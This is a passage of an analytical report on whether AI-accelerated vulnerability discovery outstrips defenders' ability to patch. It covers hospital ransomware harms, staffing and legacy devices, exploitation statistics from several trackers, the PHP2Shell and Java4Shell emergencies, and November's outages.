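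The national working paper found no increase in deaths at neighbouring hospitals. But Straw and colleagues cite a study by Pham and colleagues of people whose hearts stopped outside hospital. At hospitals near one under attack, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. One survivor among 22 patients would give 4.5%, so the numbers may be small and chance may explain part of the fall. Both findings could be correct, because a few minutes' delay can kill someone in cardiac arrest but most patients can wait, so the average death rate over all admissions would barely change.

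Small rural hospitals may fare worse than the national estimates suggest. The nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times as far from attacked rural hospitals as from attacked urban ones. Only about a quarter of the attacked hospitals were rural, so the estimates mostly describe places where ambulances could take patients to another hospital.

Straw and colleagues reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries and collected 316 reports of harm, 184 of them from Reddit posts. Because each report describes a particular problem, the collection is more useful for learning how attacks disrupt care than for estimating how many patients they have harmed. A 2021 attack in Ireland interrupted cancer patients' radiotherapy, and such interruptions can give tumour cells time to regrow. A French hospital cancelled operations because it could no longer verify that its instruments were sterile.

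### Recovery and the hospital's own losses

In the working paper, the number of patients treated fell by 17% to 25% in the first week of an attack and returned to normal within two to three weeks. Those figures don't show when all the computers were working again or when patients received their delayed treatment. Some services are hit harder than average. In one study of cancer care, visits for infusions such as chemotherapy initially fell by 63%.

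McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimate that an average hospital loses about $1.5 million in revenue during an attack. Attackers hit about 0.6% of US hospitals a year over the period, so the expected loss was about $9,000 per hospital each year. The estimate leaves out ransoms, repairs and legal fees, and attacks became more frequent over time, but even ten times that amount, $90,000, would barely pay for one security specialist. A hospital that considered only its own finances could reasonably decide not to hire one, because its patients would bear much of the harm.

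A hospital may leave an X-ray viewer unpatched because nobody has had time to install the update, because the manufacturer no longer provides updates, or because the radiology department won't let anyone switch the machines off. These causes look the same in data on patching speed. Hiring an engineer would help only if an update existed and the engineer were allowed to install it.

### Too few people

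The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *On the Edge* (2025) reports that only 14% of US healthcare organisations consider their security teams fully staffed, while 30% call them understaffed or severely understaffed. The council, an industry body, also interviewed 42 executives of small, rural and poorly funded providers across 31 states, according to TechTarget. Such providers had outdated systems and struggled to adopt even two-factor authentication.

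Security budgets have been growing. HIMSS (2025), an association for health information technology, surveyed 273 healthcare security professionals. The HIPAA Journal's *Survey Confirms Majority of Healthcare Orgs Plan to Increase Cybersecurity Investment* reports that 55% of organisations planned to spend more in 2025 and 4% planned to spend less.

However, much of the extra money goes to tools. Among organisations that were spending more, 57% reported a significant increase in tools but only 34% in staff, according to Chief Healthcare Executive (2025). Hospitals say they have trouble recruiting and keeping specialists, who can earn more in other industries.

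Attacks make it harder for hospitals to keep their security staff. In Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in Healthcare 2025* (2025), 37% of respondents said ransomware had made their security teams more anxious or stressed about future attacks, and 32% said the teams felt guilty that they had not stopped an attack. The survey covered organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees, so it excluded the smallest clinics.

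Sharing specialists would help, because ten small hospitals might together afford one that none could afford alone. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends that networks of providers share monitoring, technical help and emergency response, with federal and state money for extra staff. Murphy and Stone recommend that governments subsidise or carry out security audits. An audit can help a small team decide which problems to fix first, but the team still has to fix them.

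### Machines that cannot take a patch

More staff won't help when no patch exists for a machine. An intensive care unit may depend on networked ventilators, monitors, infusion pumps and dialysis machines, which may get updates late or no longer get them at all.

The security company ORDR reports that only 13% of medical devices can run endpoint protection, software that watches a machine for signs of attack. It also reports that 99% of hospitals have at least one device with a flaw that attackers have already exploited. The 99% figure doesn't show that such devices are common, because a hospital with 1,000 devices would have a 99% chance of having at least one even if only one device in 200 had such a flaw.

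*HIMSS Survey* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 60% of health systems can't protect medical devices they don't manage, based on research co-published by Elisity, a security company. Digital IT News' *RunSafe Report* describes another company's survey of 551 healthcare professionals in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. In that survey, 24% of organisations had experienced incidents affecting medical devices, and 80% of attacks on these devices disrupted care. These figures come from vendors, but they are consistent with the council's interview finding that old equipment is a common problem.

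Hospitals increasingly consider security when they buy equipment. HealthExec's *Race tightens between cybersecurity pros in healthcare and cyber bad guys everywhere* reports that 56% of organisations have rejected a device over security concerns, up from 46% in 2025. But purchasing rules affect only new machines, so a hospital that replaced a tenth of its devices each year would need a decade to apply today's rules to all of them.

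Replacing old machines may be slower still, since 41% of 101 US hospital executives expected their capital investment to fall, according to HIT Consultant's *The C-Suite Squeeze* (2026). The remedy is money for equipment. The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants the government to continue and expand a rural loan programme, although loans help only providers that can repay them. Until a hospital can replace an old machine, it can shield it from the rest of the network, but this again requires staff.

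### Nobody with the authority to stop a system

Defenders with staff and a working patch can still be breached. Equifax, a US credit reporting company, had both in March 2017, when the Apache project announced a serious flaw in Struts, its software for building web applications. Equifax's staff patched their systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it in May and took records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed at the end of July.

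An audit years before the attack on Equifax had recommended an accurate inventory and automatic patching, which might have prevented it. Murphy and Stone attribute the company's failure partly to divided authority, since one executive ran IT and another ran security. They recommend giving one senior person the power to approve changes and, in rare cases, to override other departments' priorities. They also recommend a target time for installing critical patches on every affected machine. AI might have helped Equifax find the forgotten application, but someone would still have needed the authority to act on the finding.

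Deciding when to take a system offline is harder in a hospital, where an outage can delay care. But a planned hour without the X-ray viewer on a quiet night would do far less harm than weeks of unplanned disruption. In the first week of a ransomware attack, hospitals' Medicare revenue from outpatient imaging fell by an average of 44%. A hospital can decide in advance who may stop each system, for how long, and how staff will work while it is down.

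The organisation also needs a rule for patches it chooses to postpone. Atkinson, of the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, recommends that a named person take responsibility for each delay and record what protects the system meanwhile. Each delay should have an expiry date, and the organisation should reconsider the delay at once if the flaw enters the KEV catalogue or someone publishes an exploit.

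Utilities face similar constraints, which Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describe in *How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Operators have to keep services running, have little time for testing, and run old industrial equipment alongside newer IT. In the paper's example of an electricity grid, unclear responsibility between the operator and its vendor also slows the response to a failure.

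Changing who can make these decisions costs little compared with hiring staff or buying machines, so it could help sooner, at least in organisations that have someone to repair a system once it is offline.

### Public help for towns and utilities

According to CSIS, local water and electricity utilities will improve slowly without government incentives, because they often lack money, expertise and a sense of urgency. Many rely on old industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. Some of these systems need custom patches.

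The Center for Internet Security runs the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), through which US state and local governments, including school districts, share warnings and security services. According to a note to Atkinson's article, MS-ISAC has charged for membership since 23 June 2025 and its free services have ended. Even a modest fee may deter a small town or school district, which is also less able than a state government to replace the services on its own.

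A June 2026 executive order put the Treasury in charge of a voluntary clearinghouse that coordinates work with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find and fix flaws. CSIS describes "unprecedented upheaval" in the federal cybersecurity workforce in recent years, though the order also includes plans to expand hiring. A clearinghouse can tell a water utility which flaws are most urgent, but the utility still needs people to fix them. CSIS therefore wants Congress to fund work at small businesses and local utilities as well.

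Grants can fail to reach organisations that need them. Murphy and Stone noted in 2025 that direct federal cybersecurity funding went to state and local governments but not to private organisations, which would exclude a privately run rural hospital. Conditions attached to funding may deter other organisations. The Health Sector Coordinating Council lists higher reimbursement from public insurance as one way to pay for security, but reports hesitancy about tying the money to compliance.

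Murphy and Stone would also let people sue organisations that lose their data through unreasonable security practices. This could give a large company a reason to spend more on security. They acknowledge that it may have little effect on small organisations, which may not know about the rule. A hospital without money for security also can't spend more on it, even if it might be sued. Subsidised services seem more useful for these organisations.

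### What suppliers can take over

Supporters of early access point out that suppliers can take over some of this work. Murphy and Stone note that cloud providers patch much faster than customers who run software on their own machines. For email, office software and many record systems, moving to the cloud is probably the best available way to save staff time.

Suppliers help less when a fix has to pass through several companies, as with the X-ray viewer. In 2014, the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, let attackers steal sensitive information from servers. Web server and browser users could install the fix quickly, but users of industrial controllers and network equipment waited weeks for manufacturers to rebuild and test their products. If the manufacturer had gone out of business, they never got a fix.

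When many organisations rely on one supplier, they can also fail together. After attackers hit the payments company Change Healthcare in 2024, 94% of the American Hospital Association's members reported financial harm, and more than half called it significant or serious, according to the association's *Providers Boost Cybersecurity Spending in Wake of Change Healthcare Breach* (2024). An attack the same year on Synnovis, a laboratory company serving London hospitals, led to 170 reported cases of harm and one confirmed death. Hospitals could not have prevented either attack by patching their own machines faster.

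Hospitals may still be safer relying on one well-defended supplier than running poorly defended systems themselves, but each hospital needs a plan for when that supplier fails. It also has to secure its connection to the supplier, require two-factor authentication, remove former employees' accounts and keep track of its scanners and pumps. When attacks disabled cloud-based chemotherapy systems, clinicians had to reconstruct patients' doses from memory. The supplier can restore such a system, but the hospital needs its own up-to-date copy of the doses and staff who know how to work from it.

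## Whether more discovered flaws lead to more attacks

Unpatched flaws do harm only if attackers exploit them, and attackers ignore the great majority. If AI mostly finds flaws that nobody would ever attack, a developer has little reason to delay releasing a model while defenders catch up. But if the number of attacked flaws grows with the number discovered, the hospitals and small maintainers that can't keep up will bear much of the damage.

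### The case that most discoveries are harmless

Sceptics who doubt that more discovered flaws lead to more attacks get their best numbers from VulnCheck. Its *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 1,061 vulnerabilities that people discovered with AI tools, and reports evidence that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. By then, Anthropic's search had led to 126 CVEs, and attackers had used one of them.

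Across all software, VulnCheck recorded the first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4% of the CVEs published in those months, down from 1.9% a year earlier and a peak of 2.7% in late 2023 (VulnCheck, *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, 2026). Attackers used about 200 newly published flaws within 31 days, almost the same number as in comparable groups from 2024 and 2025.

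Researchers at Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence unit, reach a similar conclusion from CISA's KEV catalogue. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) reports that published CVEs grew by 105% in a year while additions to the catalogue grew by 37%. The catalogue had already grown by 30% the year before. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) adds that attackers had used only three of the 975 flaws in Microsoft's September update.

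More discovered flaws may not lead to proportionally more attacks, because attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets and can use the same flaw against many organisations. The AI models are also finding familiar kinds of mistakes in old code, and those mistakes will eventually run out. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Talos compares them to format string flaws, a class of bug that emerged in 2000. Discoveries of format string flaws climbed until 2005 and then declined.

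Talos reported one exploited flaw out of 1,415 in Microsoft's October update. That count is less reassuring than it looks because Talos published it on the day of the update, so it can include only flaws that attackers used before the patch came out. It doesn't measure how many they exploited afterwards.

### Fixing the likeliest targets first

If attackers use only a few flaws, defenders can manage a huge backlog by repairing those first. To choose them, defenders can use the KEV catalogue and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

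Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026) applies EPSS to about 3,700 flaws with severity scores of at least 9 out of 10. About 95% had less than a 5% chance of exploitation. Only 32 had a chance of 50% or more, and 25 of those were already in the KEV catalogue. A team repairing 40 flaws a week would need nearly two years to fix all 3,700. It could fix the 185 or so with at least a 5% chance of exploitation in under five weeks, and the 32 most likely to be exploited within one week.

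Severity alone is a worse guide to which flaws will be attacked. Critical flaws are about three times as likely as high-severity ones to be attacked within 90 days. But flaws rated below critical are much more numerous, and Zero Day Clock found that they made up 61% of attacked flaws, so a team that repaired only critical flaws would miss most of the ones attackers use.

Still, the flaws at the bottom of the list can collectively do harm. If the remaining 3,500 had an average 0.5% chance of being exploited, attackers would use about 18 of them, and twice as many if the group doubled in size. A flaw also enters the KEV catalogue only after an attack, so the listing cannot protect the first victims.

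Prioritising this way helps the hospital much more than the maintainer of the image library in its X-ray viewer. The hospital can look up whether anyone has attacked a published flaw, but the maintainer has to assess privately reported flaws that ideally no attacker knows about yet, and so usually has no evidence of exploitation to sort them by.

### A small share of a larger total

The number of exploited flaws is the number disclosed multiplied by the share that attackers exploit. If disclosures double, that share has to halve for the number of exploited flaws to stay the same. At a constant share of 1.4%, attackers would exploit 71 of the 5,045 flaws disclosed in January 2026 and 150 of the 10,740 disclosed in August.

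Those monthly totals come from Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September. Greig (2026) reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by two-thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. The monthly average of published CVEs grew by roughly 80%, so the share that attackers exploited barely changed, at about 0.25%.

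Google's count is much lower than VulnCheck's, perhaps partly because a third of VulnCheck's exploited flaws are in website publishing systems, mostly WordPress plugins. The trackers also disagree about growth:

| Source of the count | Periods compared | Growth in exploited flaws | Growth in published CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrity, VulnCheck's catalogue | First half of 2026 with the previous six months | 10% | 45% |
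| Zero Day Clock, several catalogues combined | Monthly average for January–August 2026 with 2025 | 19% | about 80% |
| Rosendahl, CISA's catalogue | 2026 to the end of September with a year earlier | 37% | 105% |
| Google, its own tracking | Monthly average for January–August 2026 with 2025 | 67% | about 80% |

Exploitation has grown more slowly than discovery, as the sceptics say, but it has grown in every count. Even in VulnCheck's data, where the percentage fell, the number of exploited flaws rose by 10%. Recorded Future's *AI Hype vs. Reality* warns that a modest increase can strain organisations that sort flaws by hand, patch slowly or depend on old software.

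The falling percentage may also make the new flaws look less harmful than they are. The number of CVEs has grown partly because more organisations issue them, which lowers the exploited share even if attackers behave as before. Zero Day Clock therefore advises against dividing exploited flaws by published CVEs.

Most of the growth may also be recent. Cisco Talos' *The Q1 Vulnerability Pulse* (2026) reports that KEV numbers in the first quarter were roughly level with 2025. If additions in 2025 were spread evenly over the year, a 37% rise by September would require a rise of about 55% from April to September. VulnCheck's figures stop in June, and Garrity acknowledges that attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its disclosure, so exploitation could still catch up.

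Google attributes most of the growth to quick use of n-days, flaws that are already public. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that zero-days rose from eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026. Subtracting these from Google's totals shows that n-days rose from about 2.5 to 7 a month, three-fifths of the overall increase. In August, however, zero-days jumped to 22. One month is too little to establish a trend, but a continued rise would be bad for defenders, since faster patching can't stop an attack that comes before the patch.

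The number of serious flaws has grown too. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google rated 131 of January's flaws and 350 of August's as high-risk. High-risk flaws were still about 3% of the total.

### The BeyondTrust flaw

BeyondTrust sells software that lets technicians control computers remotely, so an attacker who breaks into the software may gain access to many machines. An autonomous AI agent from Hacktron AI found a flaw in the software that let outsiders run commands without logging in.

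Google saw one group of attackers exploit the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups within seven days. Greig reports that these groups stole data, gave themselves wider privileges and installed other malware, including cryptocurrency miners. CISA warned about the flaw in February.

A company that installed the patch nine days after disclosure would have been exposed to all six groups. Nine days is also the median time in Qualys's data for closing a flaw on one machine after a scanner detects it. A company that met CISA's new three-day deadline might have patched just in time.

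The case shows that attackers can quickly exploit a flaw that AI found for defenders, but it does not show that BeyondTrust's customers would have been safer if the agent had never found it. Without the agent, the six groups might not have discovered the flaw, or one of them might have found it later and used it before any patch existed. Google describes confirmed attacks on AI-discovered flaws as an early indicator rather than an established trend.

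### What time to exploit measures

Time to exploit is the time from a flaw's disclosure to its first known use in an attack, and it is negative if the attack came first. VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives the counts behind those medians:

| First evidence of exploitation | Flaws in 2025 | Share | Flaws in first half of 2026 | Share |
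|---|---|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of CVE publication | 256 | 29% | 116 | 23% |
| 1–31 days after | 80 | 9% | 75 | 15% |
| 32–365 days after | 228 | 26% | 156 | 32% |
| 1–2 years after | 92 | 10% | 56 | 11% |
| 2–4 years after | 117 | 13% | 37 | 7% |
| More than 4 years after | 111 | 13% | 55 | 11% |
| Total | 884 | | 495 | |

Attackers had used 39% of these flaws within 31 days, so defenders often have much less time than the median of 80 days. The counts also support Google's explanation. In half a year, attackers began using 75 flaws between one and 31 days after publication, nearly as many as in all of 2025.

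The median covers both zero-days and n-days, so it can change when the mix changes, even if attackers exploit each kind as quickly as before. The share of flaws exploited on or before publication was 23.6% in 2024, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), then rose to 29% and fell back to 23%. A smaller share of zero-days raises the median, so the latest fall hid part of the recent speed-up in attacks on published flaws. Among flaws first exploited after publication, the median fell over time from just over a year to perhaps nine months. A mean is even harder to interpret. If attackers use one flaw 60 days before disclosure and another 60 days after, the mean is zero, even though neither flaw was first exploited on the day it was disclosed.

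Trackers also define zero-days differently. Google counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers used it before a patch was publicly available, whereas VulnCheck's table uses the CVE date. About 60% of the exploited flaws Google tracked in 2026 were zero-days, compared with 23% in VulnCheck's earliest category. Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure, which is hard to reconcile with VulnCheck's figure of 39% within a month unless the two companies studied very different flaws.

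Growth in disclosures can shorten the median by itself. When people publish twice as many flaws, more of the flaws attackers turn to next will be new, even if attackers work no faster. This may explain some of the fall from 120 days to 80.

Some attacks go unseen, and others reach a catalogue late. During the half-year, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws on the real vulnerable machines it runs as decoys. CISA had listed only 12 of the 61. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counted 239 exploited flaws in the same six months, against 82 on CISA's list. If a tracker uses the listing date as the date of the first attack, late listing makes attackers look slower than they are.

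Decoys also miss many attacks. Those used by Zero Day Clock have recorded attacks on only a quarter of known exploited flaws. The figure is 45% for flaws in network devices, 2% for those in operating systems and zero for those in Apple products. An exploited share of 1.4% is therefore better read as a minimum.

### The gap between attack and repair

How long a hospital is exposed to a flaw, Faghani's "window of exposure", depends on the gap between its patch latency and the attackers' time to exploit. Subtracting one median from the other is misleading, because the danger comes from the flaws that attackers exploit much sooner than the median and the machines that organisations patch much later. For example, Verizon's median repair time of 43 days is well below VulnCheck's median time to exploit of 80 days, which would suggest that a typical organisation is never exposed.

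VulnCheck's counts suggest that, despite the shorter median, only very slow patchers lost much ground in 2026. An organisation that installed every patch exactly 31 days after the CVE appeared would have beaten the first known attack for 62% of the flaws from 2025 and 61% of those from the first half of 2026. That share would have risen from 71% to 77% for an organisation that patched on the day of publication, and fallen from 36% to 30% for one that took a year.

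When more flaws are exploited, defenders patch more of them too late, even if the percentage patched late stays the same. An organisation that patches after 31 days would have missed the first known attack on an average of 168 flaws per half-year in 2025 and 191 in the first half of 2026. These numbers overstate the danger to any one organisation, because no organisation uses all the affected products and the first known attack usually hits someone else.

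For old flaws, only patch latency still matters. About a third of the exploited flaws that Rosendahl counted in 2026 had CVEs from 2025 or earlier. Cisco Talos' *Inside the Talos 2025 Year in Review* reports that React2Shell became the most targeted flaw of the year within weeks of its disclosure in December, and that a 12-year-old flaw was still in the top ten. If an organisation never fixed the older flaw, delaying the release of the next AI model does not protect it from that flaw.

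### How breaches begin

Breach data come closer to measuring damage than counts of exploited flaws, in which a flaw used once counts the same as one used against thousands of organisations. In Verizon's 2026 report, 31% of data breaches began with the exploitation of a vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. The share that began with abuse of credentials, such as stolen passwords, fell from 22% to 13%. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that exploitation overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19-year history.

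These are shares of all breaches, so they don't show how much the number of breaches through software flaws changed. If the total number of breaches stayed the same, those through software flaws rose by 55%. If those through software flaws stayed the same, all other breaches would have fallen by 44%, which seems less likely in a year when the KEV catalogue grew by 30%. The remaining 69% of breaches began by other routes, most of which patching would not have closed.

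Verizon's data end before Mythos Preview and the surge in disclosures, so exploitation was already becoming more important without the most powerful models. Verizon suggested that attackers might already be using AI to find and exploit more flaws, but the shares alone can't show whether they were.

### How much AI has contributed

Google is also cautious about its own figures, saying only that it is "possible" that attackers use AI to study patches and published demonstrations to turn n-days into working attacks more quickly. The tests in which models built exploits from patches within hours, or for about $1,000 each, make this plausible. But attackers also had twice as many published flaws to choose from, which could increase exploitation even if they didn't use AI.

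Individual cases provide direct evidence. Zafran's *Google Confirms AI Built a Zero-Day for Mass Exploitation* (2026) reports that in May Google identified a zero-day exploit and judged with high confidence that an attacker had used AI to create it. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source administration tool. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google and the tool's vendor disrupted the plan. By November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which also promoted the company's AI defence product, described attackers as shifting to autonomous attacks.

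Flaws that researchers find with AI may be more useful to attackers than the average flaw. Google found that 50% of the likely AI-discovered flaws let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of others. It rated 58% of the likely AI-discovered flaws medium-risk, compared with 28% of others, and about 3% of each group high-risk. Google thinks these differences are largely because researchers point their AI agents at important systems, and adds that public data undercount the flaws AI finds.

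VulnCheck's 1.3% doesn't show whether attackers use AI-discovered flaws more or less than others. The 1.4% comparison figure includes flaws published years ago that attackers first used in 2026. At most 347 of the 495 flaws counted in that figure were up to a year old, or about 1% of the CVEs published in the half-year. If most of the AI-discovered flaws were also recent, attackers may have used a slightly larger share of them than of other new flaws. But the 1.3% is based on only 14 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%.

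The 1.3% also covers mainly flaws that researchers found and reported. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to disclose how, so the flaw will appear in the data only if someone notices the attack, and then as an ordinary zero-day.

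## Whether repair can be sped up quickly

Delaying a model's release helps defenders only if they can repair flaws faster by the end of the delay. A short delay may be enough if capacity can grow within months, but if it takes years, attackers will probably have a comparable model before most defenders catch up. Mozilla raised its monthly fixes more than tenfold in the spring of 2026, while the share of flaws that organisations patch in the first week has changed so little that Verizon suggested patching has a "speed of light", or upper limit. Mozilla's figure covers writing patches and Verizon's covers installing them, so some stages of repair may be easier to speed up than others.

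### AI that writes and tests patches

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested automatic repair in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched open-source programs for flaws the organisers had planted, and wrote patches without human help. Together they found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68%, at an average cost of about $152 a task.

Both percentages are shares of all 63 planted flaws. The systems found 54 and patched 43, or about 80% of those they found. A flaw counts if any of the seven systems dealt with it, so a maintainer using only one system would have got fewer patches. But the final took place before Mythos Preview and its successors, and current models would probably do better.

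A maintainer still has to accept a patch that passes a competition's tests, and the $152 doesn't cover the maintainer's time. CSIS says some experts warn that AI-written code introduces new vulnerabilities in more than 10% of cases. If that held for security patches, a maintainer might have to review every patch to find the ones that add a flaw. CSIS also concludes that the strongest results for AI repair still come from controlled or pilot settings.

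There is little direct evidence on how often maintainers accept AI-written fixes. The Linux developer Lorenzo Stoakes reviews less code because of AI-generated work. Gascón describes a proposal by Node.js maintainers for tools that would keep each report's history so that reviewers don't have to reconstruct it, while people would still make every decision. Neither account gives an acceptance rate, so DARPA's 68% can't be converted into a number of repairs that would reach users.

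Even if maintainers accepted every patch, the benefit would depend on how fast users installed them. The table below gives a rough idea of how much, using the rates in Landolt and colleagues' game for a single flaw when both sides have Mythos Preview. Damage is again measured in weeks of attack on a completely unpatched population. In one case, AI cuts patch writing and testing to a week each, the fastest the game allows. In the other, vendors work at the old speed but users install patches in half the time.

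| Time until every user has the patch | Damage with no change | Damage with faster writing and testing | Damage with installation time halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 weeks | 7.6 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| 18 weeks | 12.1 | 8.2 | 7.6 |
| 52 weeks | 29.1 | 25.2 | 16.1 |

Writing and testing patches faster prevents about four weeks' worth of damage in every row. That halves the damage if everyone has the patch within nine weeks, but reduces it by only 13% if installation takes a year. For slow installers, speeding up installation is much more useful.

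### Vendors and banks that can hire

Large vendors have shown that they can write many more patches at short notice. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Microsoft issued 622 fixes in July, up from 206 in June and a record at the time.

Larger releases are also riskier to install. Suppose, for illustration, that each fix has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking something on a customer's system. A customer who needs all 206 fixes then has about a 2% chance that something breaks, and one who needs all 622 has about a 6% chance. The risk grows with the number of fixes unless Microsoft's testing improves at the same rate.

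Customers can hire too, if they have the money. Hendrix and Faler note that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the bugs that Mythos found. CNBC reported the hiring in October, six months after Anthropic announced the model. So a very rich organisation can add many workers within half a year, though this doesn't show how much faster the bank now repairs flaws. New contractors have to learn from the bank's own engineers which systems depend on each other.

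A county hospital can't follow this example. It may even end up worse off, because a bank that hires 1,000 people draws some of them from the same pool as hospitals and their service providers. Training more specialists would enlarge the pool, but probably not within a release delay of a few months.

### October's PHP emergency

PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. On 20 October 2026, news leaked of two critical flaws in it, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell. Either flaw let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. One could be triggered when a web request used up its allotted memory at the wrong moment, which left PHP working with half-prepared data. According to *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026), the official advice was to take websites offline until PHP's developers released a patch, which they did the next day.

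Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that some attackers tried to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before a patch was available. Attacks became widespread shortly after the patch was released.

Deniz's team updated more than 300 websites within 24 hours. It already had a list of the PHP version on each server and had automated the upgrades. Deniz promotes the tool that provided both, and one prepared team is weak evidence about the average team, but the case shows that patching web servers doesn't always have to take weeks.

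Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* measures uptake more broadly by scanning the internet and counting services that move to a fixed version. It also shows that uptake could not be complete, because PHP 8.1 and older versions got no official release. Three of them got only source-code changes, which somebody has to build into a working program. Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions. An owner who needs to move a website to a newer version of PHP may have to rewrite parts of the site first, and automation doesn't remove the need for that work.

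PHP is also built into routers, storage devices and other equipment whose owners may not know it is there. The security writer Sanabria advised fixing public websites first and treated the rest as low-risk if kept off untrusted networks. That order is sensible, but it leaves the slowest repairs for later.

In the second week of the emergency, Sanabria had seen attacks on decoy machines but no evidence of breaches, and thought defenders were lucky that the flaws were so hard to exploit. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports something similar. That luck might not have lasted, since Deniz recounts that a researcher took only about 19 hours to break into an unpatched server set up as a challenge with $2,000 in Bitcoin. The lack of known breaches is therefore weak evidence that defenders patched fast enough.

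PHP was one of several emergencies that week. Gascón also lists a serious bug in Node.js, another dating back to 2014 in the code-hosting software GitLab, and a certificate authority whose secret keys anyone could recover. A team that could handle any one of these in a day might not have been able to handle them all.

### November's Java emergency

Java4Shell followed four weeks later. It was a flaw in the Java runtime, the program that every Java application needs to run. According to GreyNoise's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938) Activity 2026* (2026), the faulty code had been in Java 17 since January 2023. Developers released the fix on 17 November. Thirteen minutes later, the security company Calif published the cause of the flaw and an input that triggered it, though researchers held back their working exploits.

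*Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (Kovacs, 2026) reports exploitation attempts by 19 November, while Cisco, Red Hat and other companies were still working on fixes for their own products. Many products contain a copy of the Java runtime, so their users, like the hospital with the X-ray viewer, had to wait for the manufacturer to rebuild and test the product, and two days is very little time to do that.

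Defenders were lucky again. CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026) found no mass exploitation by 30 November, perhaps because attackers have to tailor the exploit to each application. The flaw also affected only systems with certain recent Intel and AMD processors, and the standard versions of Java 8 and 11 didn't have it, so some organisations were safe because they had never upgraded.

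Java users already had to deal with frequent updates. Foojay's *What Java4Shell Teaches About Patching Java at AI Speed* (2026) counts four runtime updates in 29 days, about one every ten days. An organisation that needed two weeks to test an update would still have been testing the first when the second arrived. If it switched to the newest version each time, it might never finish testing any of them. Writing patches faster makes this worse unless testing gets faster too.

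### Automatic updates and reasons to wait

Automatic updates are the most direct way to install patches faster, and they already work for browsers. Before automating updates for business software, an organisation needs an inventory, a way to test each application and a way to undo a bad update. Many organisations could build these for their web servers within months, so a short delay to a model's release could help them if they started at once. A delay that short would do little for a hospital whose old scanners no longer get patches.

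But installing every new version as soon as it comes out is also risky, because attackers sometimes publish a malicious version of a trusted program. This happened to LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to AI models, in the same week as the PHP emergency. Some package managers, the programs that fetch and update software components, now offer "cooldowns" as protection. *This Week in Package Management* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a new setting for Ruby's package manager that can skip any version published in the last seven days.

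A seven-day cooldown gives others time to notice a malicious version, but it also delays genuine security fixes. Rapid7 found that most exploitation starts within that first week, so a user who applied the cooldown to every update would be unprotected during that period. The user could exempt security fixes, but an attacker might then label a malicious version as a security fix.

### Which November outages came from patches

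Between 12 and 17 November, a series of failures hit banks, airlines, technology companies and the US government. Many people blamed hurried security patches. In *Incidents in the news*, Hochstein (2026) collected the reported causes of nine of these failures and found an explicit link to vulnerability patching in only one, at the National Security Agency. According to the reporting, none involved a cyberattack.

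| Organisation | Reported cause | Link to security patches |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Systems failed to restart after PHP patches | Confirmed by the director of national intelligence |
| JPMorgan Chase | A "software bug" in its own hardware systems | Suspected |
| Microsoft | Partly a failure during a server upgrade | Suspected |
| Apple | A faulty internal update | Suspected |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | New equipment in Arkansas flooded an older network with data | Officials describe an equipment replacement, not a patch |
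| Workday | A backup site wrote to live databases | None reported |
| United, Marriott and Anthropic | No technical cause reported by 18 November | None reported |

The NSA's internal network for classified messages was disrupted for three days. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said patching had caused some systems "to not come back up ... as expected" (Matishak 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*). CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources who gave the same cause.

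A patch therefore caused this outage, but it's less clear that haste did. NSA's *News & Highlights* page dates the agency's advice to patch PHP to 21 October, 27 days before the outage, and describes the work that caused it as "scheduled routine maintenance". The agency may have had time to test the patch and still missed the problem. Matishak (2026) also reported in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that it was unknown on the second day whether AI had found the flaw the agency was patching.

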